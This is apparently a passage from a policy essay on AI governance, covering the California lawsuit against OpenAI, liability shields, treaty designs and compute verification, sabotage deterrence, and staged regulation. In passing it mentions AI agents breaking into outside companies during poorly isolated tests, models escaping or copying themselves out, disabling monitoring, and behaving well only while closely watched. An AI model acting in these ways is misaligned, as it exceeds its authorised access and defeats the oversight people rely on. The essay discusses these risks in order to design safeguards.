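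OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The claim that every lab has identified the problem could also count against OpenAI, because a widely known risk is easier to foresee. The reports and safeguards matter mainly to whether a court still needs to order changes.

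The state has yet to prove these allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta described the case in his newsletter on 22 November, when it was six days old. No ruling had appeared by the end of the month.

### Orders before the damage

California wants injunctions, which are court orders requiring someone to do something or to stop doing it. Unlike damages, an injunction can come before anyone is hurt. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days, a preliminary injunction that lasts until trial, and a permanent injunction after trial. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court.

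Before trial, the judge doesn't yet know who is right. In a 1986 case, the American judge Richard Posner described the decision with a formula. The court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses, and H<sub>d</sub> is the irreparable harm to the defendant if it grants the order by mistake. If P is 10%, a refusal would risk $10 billion of harm and a mistaken order would cost the company $500 million, the two sides are $1 billion and $450 million, so the court should act. Most judges would still refuse on such a weak case, since they usually want the plaintiff to show a good chance of winning and a specific, likely harm.

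An injunction is therefore easier to get against a known danger to a known person. In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe filed an *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She said ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported that he had been arrested and was about to be released. Her complaint warned that the danger would grow once he could use ChatGPT again.

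The other extreme is the suit that Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups prepared in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups seek only an injunction and rely heavily on executives' own statements about catastrophe. As private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, they must show that they have lost money or property, which the attorney general need not do. They would also have to propose an order precise enough to enforce, such as one requiring a company to disconnect its hacking tests from the internet. An order to make AI safe would be too vague for anyone to be sure whether a company had obeyed it.

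Courts are too slow to stop an attack that takes hours. Injunctions are better suited to a dangerous practice that continues for months, such as testing with poor isolation, provided someone outside the company finds out about it.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for oversight

Dean Ball would instead offer developers protection from liability as an incentive. Under his scheme, the government authorises several private bodies to oversee frontier developers, and each developer can choose whether to join one. If the body certifies that the developer meets a heightened standard of care, victims can't sue the developer for harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

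Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. Nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster used its lines, and he thinks intelligence can be misused in so many ways that almost any harm could be called foreseeable. He also expects lawyers to pursue whichever company has the most money. For example, a Chinese start-up built an agent called Manus on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had harmed Americans, Anthropic would have been the easiest company for them to sue, whatever its share of the blame. If courts set the standards, judges and juries without technical training would write them, in the order that accidents happened. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability meant that makers of vaccines, aircraft and other products could not afford insurance, or sometimes could not get any.

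The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because a power company can't tell how its customers use the current, while an AI company can read requests, refuse them and close accounts. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit use among the safeguards that only a developer can provide. His better argument is that a certifier can specify in advance how much monitoring is enough, whereas a jury decides afterwards, knowing that the monitoring failed.

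When certifiers compete, developers may also choose the most lenient one. Bond issuers choose and pay credit-rating agencies, and these agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom and relies on the government to oversee the certifiers. The government would need enough funding and skilled officials to recognise a lax certifier before a disaster occurs, and Ball warns that Congress might underfund a government body for frontier AI.

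Weil's work suggests a further objection. A certified company gains nothing in court by exceeding the standard, whereas under strict liability it would profit from any new method that prevents harm. Victims also often go uncompensated, since the criminal who misused the model can rarely pay them. A fund like the one for vaccine injuries, financed by certified developers, would compensate victims and, if safer companies paid less, give developers some reason to exceed the standard.

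The liability protection Ball proposes covers only misuse by customers. He accepts that a developer should face liability if a model escapes from a test and harms outsiders, so California's case against OpenAI could go ahead under his scheme.

The scheme also depends on the threat of the lawsuits it would restrict, because developers would join to avoid them. If certification costs $50 million a year, a developer will join if it expects misuse claims of $200 million, but not if it expects $20 million. A start-up with few assets has little to lose from lawsuits and therefore little reason to join, although its model may be just as dangerous. Compulsory insurance would give the start-up a reason to join, because certification would lower its premium by removing misuse claims.

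## Agreements between states

Courts and regulators can act only against developers within their reach, but a pathogen or a rogue AI system can cross borders, so a country with careful laws could still suffer from another country's mistake. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports two further reasons researchers give for governments to act together. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking who is training what will probably need several governments, and governments that fear falling behind may neglect safety.

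### Whether states already have a duty to act

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The precautionary principle appears in treaties on the climate, the oceans, biodiversity and chemicals. It has become a general principle of international law, and it now covers human health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
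2. The principle requires states to act and does not merely allow them to. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
3. The right to life obliges governments to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats to people abroad.
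4. Many experts think AI might cause human extinction. States must therefore assess that risk and regulate AI, for instance by licensing and supervising developers, even though nobody has proved the danger.

The claim about general principles of law is the weakest. In 2006, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as such a principle. The 2011 chamber saw only "a trend" in that direction. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite all three only in footnotes. A customary rule also requires states to act as if it binds them, and so far very few governments have treated precaution against AI extinction risk as an obligation.

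The right to life gives the argument a firmer basis, although the case law is mixed. The European Court of Human Rights has traditionally asked whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. In 1997 it rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they could not show a specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues argue that later decisions are broader. The United Nations Human Rights Committee now expects states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies, and the European Court has applied the right to life to dangers from a waste tip and a reservoir.

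These later decisions help less than they seem to. The waste tip ruling came only after the tip, in Istanbul, had exploded and killed 39 people, two years after experts warned of the danger. In a 2022 case about rising seas, the Human Rights Committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could make the same argument about AI until shortly before harm occurred.

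Enforcement is a bigger problem. Druzin and colleagues look to human rights bodies because it may be hard to find another international court with jurisdiction. But the United States does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, China has never ratified the treaty that the committee supervises, and neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A ruling by the European Court of Human Rights would have some effect because it can bind Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but it would not bind the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

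Precaution is more useful to governments that want to regulate than to people who want to force them to. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a respected source. A country that banned a dangerous foreign model could make a similar defence. It would still need an adequate risk assessment, since the European Union lost an earlier dispute over hormone-treated beef because it lacked one.

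### Three designs for a treaty

A new treaty could state the duty clearly and specify who checks compliance. A framework convention sets aims and institutions first and leaves specific limits to later agreements, called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would begin with audits and stop development only if the risk is unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it under present conditions, has drafted an outright prohibition.

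| | Framework convention | Conditional treaty | MIRI's prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each protocol sets its own | Training compute above an agreed figure | Training above 10^24 operations, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
| Obligation | Cooperate and report at first, with limits later | Submit to audits, and pause if the risk is unacceptable | Stay below the caps and do not build superintelligence |
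| Inspector | Often none until a protocol creates one | An international network of AI safety institutes | A new international agency |
| Sanction | Usually weak until a protocol adds one | An order to pause development | Orders to pause, then "Protective Actions" by other members |
| Exit | Usually possible after a few years, with a year's notice | Usually none unless the text grants it, under general treaty law | A country outside the treaty loses access to AI chips |

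A framework convention is the easiest kind of agreement to join, because countries can sign before they agree on how dangerous AI is. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is of this general kind. Its drafters deliberately kept the principles broad, and Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address extinction.

The drawback of a framework convention is the wait for protocols with binding limits. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no limits on chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol, which added them, was agreed about two and a half years later. The 1992 climate convention's first protocol with binding targets, agreed in Kyoto, came into force 13 years after the convention was agreed. A framework convention for AI would therefore make sense only if the main powers were nearly ready to negotiate the first protocol.

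The Montreal Protocol also shows how a treaty can attract members. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, so each new member left those countries with fewer trading partners, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. An AI treaty could restrict trade in chips in the same way, since a handful of companies make the most advanced ones and the machines for producing them. However, the chemical industry could sell substitutes for the banned products, while a frontier developer has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

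### Audits first, or a ban

Governments that think the danger is exaggerated would lose little under a conditional treaty, because development would continue unless audits found a serious problem. The auditors would examine a developer's models, its security against theft and how it makes decisions.

The threshold is already contentious. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, could reach the lowest figure in about a month, while the highest is half the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. Some proposals set several thresholds. One would allow models above 10^23 operations only in a joint international laboratory and ban any above 2.5 × 10^25.

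The treaty's success could depend more on who bears the burden of proof than on the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues accept that current tests cannot show a model to be safe, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that much of the evidence will be open to dispute. A disputed result would let development continue if auditors had to show that the model is dangerous, but would stop it if the developer had to show that the model is safe. Governments may also be tempted to have their own institutes audit national companies leniently. Requiring auditors from at least two other countries would make that harder.

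An order to pause works on a company whose government enforces it. If the government refuses, the other members need a stronger measure, such as cutting off the country's supply of chips.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft relies on limits that inspectors can check:

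- Training below 10^22 operations needs no approval.
- For training between 10^22 and 10^24, a government must send the agency the training code in advance. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the training may go ahead, but the agency can extend the deadline.
- Above the caps, training is illegal unless two-thirds of the agency's council approve an exception.
- Within 120 days, governments must move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into sites that they have declared to the agency. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

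MIRI describes the figures as guesses. The 10^24 cap is a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, so the treaty would end frontier model training as companies now practise it. But a fixed cap would not stay effective for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match GPT-4 within the cap less than two years after GPT-4 was trained. Even a threefold yearly fall would let them do so in less than three years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and lets the head of the agency change the caps immediately for up to 30 days.

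Eight members of the agency's 15-member council could order a surprise inspection, and the great powers would have seats but no veto. This avoids the deadlock of the autonomous weapons talks. But the United States, China and Russia would be much less likely to sign, because smaller countries could outvote them and send inspectors to their most secret data centres.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why exit terms matter. A member can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, kept the reactor and plutonium it had acquired as a member, and tested a weapon in 2006. Three months is also long enough for a large training run, so an AI treaty should require a country to give up or disable its large clusters before its withdrawal takes effect. MIRI's draft would partly do this by allowing only members to own chips that could contribute to superintelligence.

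### How inspectors would check

Each of these treaties would need verification, meaning methods by which one party checks that another is keeping to the agreement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is most plausible for large sites that a government has declared. The checks could work like this:

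1. Inspectors count the chips. They record serial numbers at the factory, follow each chip to its buyer and compare the records with what they later find on site.
2. They find and visit the data centres. Satellites can spot large cooling systems and power lines. With cooling, 50,000 H100s need roughly 70 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 American homes.
3. They check what a cluster runs. The developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training between the saved copies and see whether the results match.
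4. They look for sites that nobody declared, using intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

If a developer has saved 1,000 intervals and falsified 20 of them, inspectors who repeat 100 have about an 88% chance of catching at least one false interval. Repeating 100 intervals takes a tenth of the computing power of the original run, which is a lot but may be tolerable for a few very large models.

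| Check | What exists today | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Company sales records and export licences, but no complete international register | Smuggled chips and those sold before the treaty |
| Inspecting data centres | Satellite images, electricity records and visits | Chips spread over many small sites |
| Checking what a cluster runs | Logs, interviews and repeated samples, if the developer cooperates | Training that looks like ordinary use, and more efficient methods |

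Engineers have also proposed chips that would securely report what computations they run. Nobody has shown that such a chip could resist months of tampering by a government that owns it.

Small errors in counting chips could matter. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If inspectors were tracking five million H100s and lost 1% of them, the missing 50,000 could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than California's threshold for a frontier model. A government could hide them by putting 1,000 in each of 50 ordinary-looking buildings, though training one model across so many sites would be slower and harder.

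Very small clusters are less of a worry for training from scratch, because sixteen H100s at 40% of full speed would take five years to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations. But the same chips would reach the 10^23 cap on further training of an existing model in six months. Someone with a stolen or downloaded model could therefore break that rule without owning a cluster large enough that it must be declared.

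Inspectors are more likely to discover a secret project the longer it takes. If they have a 20% chance of discovering it each month, they will catch a three-month project about half the time and a twelve-month project 93% of the time. Limits on the size of undeclared clusters are therefore useful even when some clusters escape notice, because smaller clusters slow a project down.

Inspectors may find it harder to establish what a declared cluster is doing than where it is. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing text, as it does when it serves customers. More efficient methods also leave little physical trace. METR needed eleven weeks to study progress at one company, even with that company's help. Inspectors from a rival country would also want access to the code and weights that a government most wants to protect. They could run their tests inside the data centre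 on equipment that both sides had examined, and take away only the results, but governments would first have to build that equipment and trust it.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed mainly on ways to discuss the risks of AI. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel whose preliminary report appeared in July 2026. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises the evidence but does not recommend particular policies, and neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

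The American position had hardened by September. On 22 September, in his last address to the General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to put guardrails on AI. The same day, President Trump promised American leadership and rejected "globalist" control of AI, according to Clark's *Trump* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of Guterres's successor critical. A new secretary-general can bring governments together but cannot make the United States or China accept limits on AI.

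The United States and China have made some progress between themselves. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue's name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

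The hotline could still be valuable. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, Beijing might well have suspected the American government. But OpenAI did not know for several days that its agents were responsible, and American officials could not have used the hotline to tell Beijing before they knew themselves.

Trump then ruled out closer cooperation. On 26 September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and explained, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), Al Jazeera). In early October he again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

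The two presidents met again in November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation there, while Xi asked the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. The next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). China's own short record of the meeting adds little detail. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (Ordoñez, 2026) found little concrete beyond a joint statement.

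The most specific result concerns military AI, and even that is loosely worded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said the agreement covered any "major military operation", according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These descriptions differ greatly, because a drone choosing a single target makes a military decision, but few people would call that a major operation.

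China is more willing to support international institutions. It has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese researchers, calls for a system centred on the United Nations. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that AI could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that the article doesn't call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Neither government has publicly backed anything like MIRI's caps.

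Trump has a point that a leading country may lose its lead if it shares its technology, but an incident hotline or an inspection of declared chips need not reveal how to train a better model. A lead also doesn't protect against an accident in either country. If the United States eventually wants China to accept limits, it can offer more in return while it is still ahead. But Bessent argues that the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips for China four days before he spoke.

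### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any country close to dominating the world through AI would face sabotage from its rivals. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers.

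A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly corrupt the training or damage the chips, then openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies and data centres, and finally bomb them. Knowing this, each side would hold back from the most threatening projects. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require trust, and large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reduce the danger of escalation by making the steps clear in advance and building data centres far from cities.

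The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in an important respect, because a country that waited for its rival to complete a superintelligence might have no way to respond afterwards. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so neither gains much by striking first. With superintelligence, a country would have to strike before its rival's project succeeded, on incomplete evidence about what the project could do.

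Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if a rival's AI project succeeds and 10 units in the conflict that sabotaging it would start. If sabotage were sure to work, the government would gain on average by attacking once it thought the project had more than a 10% chance of succeeding. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that would have failed anyway. The government would also have a reason to hurry if the rival was moving its chips underground, since waiting a year for better intelligence could cut the chance of successful sabotage from 80% to 30%.

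Sabotage might not stop the project, because the rival could keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere and its researchers would still know their methods. The rival might also retaliate, and both sides have nuclear weapons. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and training a model is not an armed attack.

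MIRI's draft treaty carries some of the same danger because it allows members to take action against a country that breaks the rules. Its notes compare a superintelligence built outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". But members would have inspectors' reports and a procedure for settling disputes before anyone acted, whereas under deterrence alone each government would rely on its own spies.

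Accidents would be especially dangerous because a government that expected sabotage could easily mistake an ordinary data centre fire or failed training run for an attack. The new channel between Washington and Beijing would be useful then, provided the two governments had already agreed to use it for accidents as well as for rogue AI.

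## Keeping rules current and society prepared

Some government rules for AI will turn out to be wrong, and some attacks and accidents will happen despite good rules. Adaptive capacity is the ability to change rules when the evidence changes and to absorb harm that prevention misses.

### Ways to update a rule

A legislature can write a law's aim into the statute and let an agency adjust the numbers. The EU's AI Act does this with its compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change the figure itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Passing the Act, by comparison, took more than three years.

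The difference in speed matters because the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of six each year, by Ho and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about two-fifths of the compute after six months and 1/216 of it after three years.

Legislators can also require regular reviews. California's Department of Technology, for example, must reconsider the definitions in SB 53 every year. However, the legislature can ignore the results of a review.

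An expiry date is harder to ignore because the rule lapses unless legislators renew it, but a useful rule can also end this way by accident. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks, lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute. Congress restored it about six weeks later.

For severe risks, it is safer to put an expiry date on a permission than on a safeguard. If officials are slow or legislators can't agree on renewal, the permission ends and the safeguard stays in place. However, useful products may be withdrawn for no good reason, so this approach suits only activities where a mistake could cause severe harm.

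### Utah's staged pilot

Utah has used a temporary permission to let AI prescribe medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with another state agency to relax a rule for one product for a limited time. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's appointment. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. Supervision loosens in three stages:

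1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews only a sample.

Accounts of the last stage differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which relies on the company's blog post, reports a monthly sample of 10%, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

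This resembles the adaptive speed limit, since the permitted scale grows as reassuring results come in. Staging also has critics. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend an earlier pilot that renews prescriptions. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen warned that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the acne system needs federal approval as a medical device.

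The staging seems reasonable for acne. A bad reaction to a cream harms one patient, who can usually stop using it, and physicians can correct the AI before it treats many more people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the pilot to 12 months and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

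### Staging for catastrophic risks

A regulator could not simply copy this scheme for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because a short record without accidents is too little evidence of safety. If 500 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing at the same confidence level that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million uses without one, and the first failure could be the catastrophe. The regulator would have to rely instead on earlier signs of danger, such as attempts to disable monitoring, and on tests in which experts try to make the system fail.

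Early stages would also have to limit what the system can do rather than how many people use it, because one user could cause the whole loss. They could, for instance, withhold internet access or the ability to run code, and later stages could restore these abilities one at a time.

Sampling would be inadequate too. If five of 1,000 sessions are dangerous, a random 10% sample will miss all five about 59% of the time. Software would have to monitor every session, and people would have to examine those it flags. Even then, a model that recognises close supervision might behave well only until the supervision loosens, so a good record in the first stage would not be enough to justify moving to the next.

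Finally, the regulator would need the power to move a system back a stage on its own authority. In Utah, all parties, including the company, must sign any amendment to the safety protocol. A substantially new version of a model should go back to the first stage. None of this can work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it.

### When adjustment weakens a rule

Governments can revise rules to relax them as well as to tighten them. The EU's duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to start a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. According to *The National Law Review*'s July article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, it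 delayed the first deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

The delay had a good reason, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, which made compliance hard. The same amendment also tightened the law by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of people without their consent. But the delay left people with less protection and penalised companies that had spent money to be ready on time. Companies also help to write European technical standards, so they may have less reason to hurry if they expect lateness to bring another extension.

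The postponement did not apply to the duties for frontier models, but it suggests that they could be weakened too. The EU passed the amendment as ordinary legislation about eight months after the Commission proposed it, which shows that a rule can be weakened quickly even if only a legislature can change it.

One protection is to make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. An agency could tighten a rule on frontier AI immediately, but would have to publish its evidence and wait several months before relaxing it. Over time this could leave companies with unnecessary rules, so the agency should also have to answer any well-supported request to relax one.

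### What public bodies can do now

An agency can revise rules sensibly only if its staff understand the technology and can examine it. Three public bodies do most of this work for Western governments.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Very small; Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | More than 125 staff in 2025, paid from wider Commission budgets |
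| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Can demand access to evaluate a model |
| Power over a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine its developer |

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research directorate inside a government department, can publish findings that companies might prefer not to publish themselves. For example, it found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. But its access depends on good relations with the companies it examines. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The inspection powers the government proposed in October would reduce this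 dependence if Parliament grants them.

The American centre is in a worse position. Its director resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November, staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

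Working closely with the White House could help the centre, since its warnings are useless if nobody with authority hears them. The lack of public information is a bigger concern. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. Outsiders can't tell whether the tests are good or whether officials have ignored a bad result. Some work still reaches the public through partners. In October, the company Scale AI published a test of models' chemistry risks, developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

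A bill that a House committee approved in June would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make it harder for an administration to close or underfund the centre. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for the centre, and that it place staff inside frontier companies. The report was published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

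The request for staff is reasonable. If a public body reviewed 15 frontier models a year and gave five people eleven weeks on each, the time METR spent at Anthropic, it would need about 18 full-time staff for these reviews alone. It would need others to develop tests, investigate incidents and advise on new rules.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three, but its staff also handle many other parts of the AI Act. The Commission's power to fine frontier developers is a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will act.

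### The coordination gap

Even a well-staffed regulator will miss something. If safeguards stop 99% of serious attacks and attackers make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies write their safety policies on the assumption that prevention will work. The policies cover the company's own model but rarely set out what cloud providers, hospitals, governments and other developers should do together if a dangerous model escapes. In a crisis, these organisations would be discussing the most important questions with each other for the first time.

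The break-in at Hugging Face, a few months after the paper appeared, fits this description. If every developer had had an agreed emergency contact, Hugging Face and OpenAI might have connected their investigations sooner.

Mengesha attributes the gap to companies preparing too little for emergencies, because each bears the whole cost of its preparation while much of the benefit goes to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments about climate change, players cooperated when they knew how much they had to contribute to avoid a disaster, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know this threshold.

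He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work like this:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's systems but does not improve itself.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
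3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, for instance two organisations that each expect the other to warn hospitals.
4. The participants practise together and revise their plans after exercises and real incidents.

Other fields already have parts of such a system. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators share a scale for describing accidents, so they don't have to debate terminology during an emergency.

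A filed plan could be as empty as some promises in company frameworks. Mengesha accepts that companies might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and he suggests bonds that a company would lose if it didn't act when its plan said it would. The bond would have to be large. If suspending a model costs $100 million and the authority has a 50% chance of noticing that the company hasn't suspended it, a bond below $200 million gives the company no financial reason to keep its word.

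A basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. Governments could start now and add bonds later. They would have to keep some details secret, because an attacker could benefit from knowing exactly what triggers a response.

### Measures that are useful either way

Governments disagree about how dangerous AI will become, so it helps to find measures that are worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. Fist and colleagues call these "low-regret" policies. In their view, such measures should address only serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and bring clear benefits or low costs whatever happens. They should also not penalise careful companies and countries or create a regulator that is likely to be misused.

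In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend several ways to give the government better information, including public reporting by companies, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence on foreign AI. Other recommendations would speed up the development of technology for verifying agreements, through prizes, test equipment and a demonstration data centre. They estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on verification, so modest funding could make a large difference.

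Their measures to help society withstand attacks include:

- free AI tools and computing power for people who defend important software
- automatic translation of old, insecure code into a programming language that prevents many common flaws
- $80 million a year for genetic sequencing of samples from travellers, sewage and hospitals, to detect new pathogens early
- stockpiles of respirators and medicines, and factories ready to make more
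- large trials of ways to clean indoor air, including a type of ultraviolet light.

Most of these easily meet the authors' test. Better outbreak detection would help against natural diseases, and safer software would help against ordinary criminals. The case is weaker for the proposed tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment. These would cost American companies sales and could make China less willing to cooperate, even though the authors also want the two countries to write joint guidelines. Whether such controls are low-regret depends on how much one expects cooperation to achieve.

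Some measures may also arrive late. In August, the authors expected models as capable as Claude Mythos to be widely available to Chinese organisations by the end of 2026, but they set a 2030 deadline for translating old code. The backlog of unrepaired flaws suggests that the quickest gains will probably come from helping maintainers fix software that people already use.

### Resilience instead of restrictions

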